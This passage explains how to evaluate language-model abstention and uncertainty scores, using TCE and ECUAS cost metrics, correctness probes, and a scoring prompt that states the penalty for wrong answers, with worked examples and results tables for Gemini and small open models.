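In the earlier example of 100 questions, the error rate was 10% on the 50 most certain answers, 40% on the next 30 and 60% on the 20 least certain. The table's figures hold only if the test set has the same error rates as the set used for fitting.

| Target | Questions answered | Error rate counted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 29% | 24 points |
| 10% | 50 | 10% | 0 |
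| 20% | 50 | 10% | 10 points |
| 30% | 100 | 29% | 1 point |

The TCE over these four targets is about 9 points, even though nothing changed between fitting and testing. The score takes only three values, so the system can't get close to every target. It also can't reach 5% if it answers anything, because a tenth of its most certain answers are wrong and no threshold separates those from the correct ones. When a system refuses everything, Phillips and colleagues count its error rate as the base rate, here 29%.

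Phillips and colleagues found a similar lower limit on the error rate in real data when they tested four text models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and biomedical questions. With Ministral 8B on the biomedical questions in BioASQ, the entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% unless the model refused nearly every question. When they tuned the threshold to a strict target, the recorded error rate was well above it. Some of this overshoot may come from counting complete refusal as the base rate, but a user who needs a 5% error rate has no usable system either way.

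Combining an entropy measure with a correctness probe lowered the TCE in most tests. The probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict, from the model's internal representation of the question, whether the model will answer correctly. With Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA, many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of 0, but the probe gave them different scores. The clearest exception to the improvement in TCE was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest of the three datasets, where the models produced fewer right answers for the probe to learn from.

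Unlike the methods Seifi and colleagues compared, the probe needs labels and access to the model's internals. The evidence comes from short answers by small text models, so a probe for a multimodal model might behave differently.

TCE has two weaknesses as a safety measure. With a target error rate of 20%, it penalises an actual rate of 10% as heavily as one of 30%, although only the higher rate exceeds the target. It also doesn't account for how many questions the system answers. A team should report the signed difference between the actual and target error rates at the target it plans to use, along with the coverage (the share of questions answered) at that target.

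### Measuring the cost to the user

If the costs are known, the simplest test of the whole system is the average cost on fresh questions. Estienne and colleagues set the cost of a wrong answer to 1 and the cost of a refusal to γ, which gives:

average cost = coverage × error rate among answers given + γ × (1 − coverage)

In the ten-answer example with errors at $5, γ is 0.2. Keeping only the two most certain answers costs 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 times the cost of an error per question, or $8 for all ten.

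A developer can't pick one γ when users have different costs. The ECUAS metrics, described earlier, average the cost over all refusal costs and penalise a badly calibrated score for the high-cost decisions it causes.

Estienne and colleagues argue that developers can't tell which system to choose from separate metrics for answers and uncertainty. They tested four text models on 455 TriviaQA questions and checked the answers by hand. Asking the model to state its confidence gave a slightly lower error rate with every model, but seldom the best uncertainty scores. The table compares this method with using the probability of the answer's tokens for two of the models. Lower is better in every column, and *n* = 0 gives more weight than *n* = 1 to users for whom a refusal does little harm.

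| Model and score | Error rate | AURC | ECUAS, *n* = 0 | ECUAS, *n* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, token probability | 0.119 | 0.025 | 0.272 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stated confidence | 0.108 | 0.024 | 0.462 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, token probability | 0.064 | 0.015 | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stated confidence | 0.059 | 0.016 | 0.503 | 0.113 |

The two scores have almost equal AURC for each model. With *n* = 0, stated confidence does far worse, because it leads the system to accept errors that a cautious user would want to avoid. With *n* = 1, it does slightly better for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is weak evidence, since the model made fewer than 30 errors, but the reversal shows that the better system can depend on how heavily the user weighs errors.

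Estienne and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics may not suit someone who plans to find the threshold by experiment and doesn't need the score to be a probability. Fitting a threshold can make up for much of the bad scaling in a score, but ECUAS doesn't take this into account. A hospital that knows its costs and has labelled data should therefore compare systems by their average cost after fitting. ECUAS is more useful to a developer who releases a model with probabilities attached and leaves the threshold to each user.

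### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A prompt can also state the penalty for an error and let the model either answer or abstain. Seifi and colleagues' abstention prompt doesn't specify a confidence threshold. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proposed a more exact prompt that gives a confidence target *t* and a scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer.

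If the model has a probability *q* of being right, answering earns on average:

*q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *q* is above *t*. Under ordinary grading, a wrong answer loses no points, so guessing always scores at least as well as saying "I don't know".

If an error costs the user $5 and a refusal costs $1, *t* is 0.8 and the penalty is 4 points. Compared with a refusal, a right answer saves $1 and a wrong answer costs an extra $4, so the points match the dollar amounts.

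The instruction works only if the model can estimate *q*. A model that overstates its confidence as much as those Seifi and colleagues tested might answer nearly every question, whatever the penalty. One way to test this is to ask the same questions with several penalties. As the penalty rises, the model should answer fewer questions, and the error rate among its answers should stay below 1 − *t*. If the error rate is higher, the system still needs an external score and a fitted threshold.
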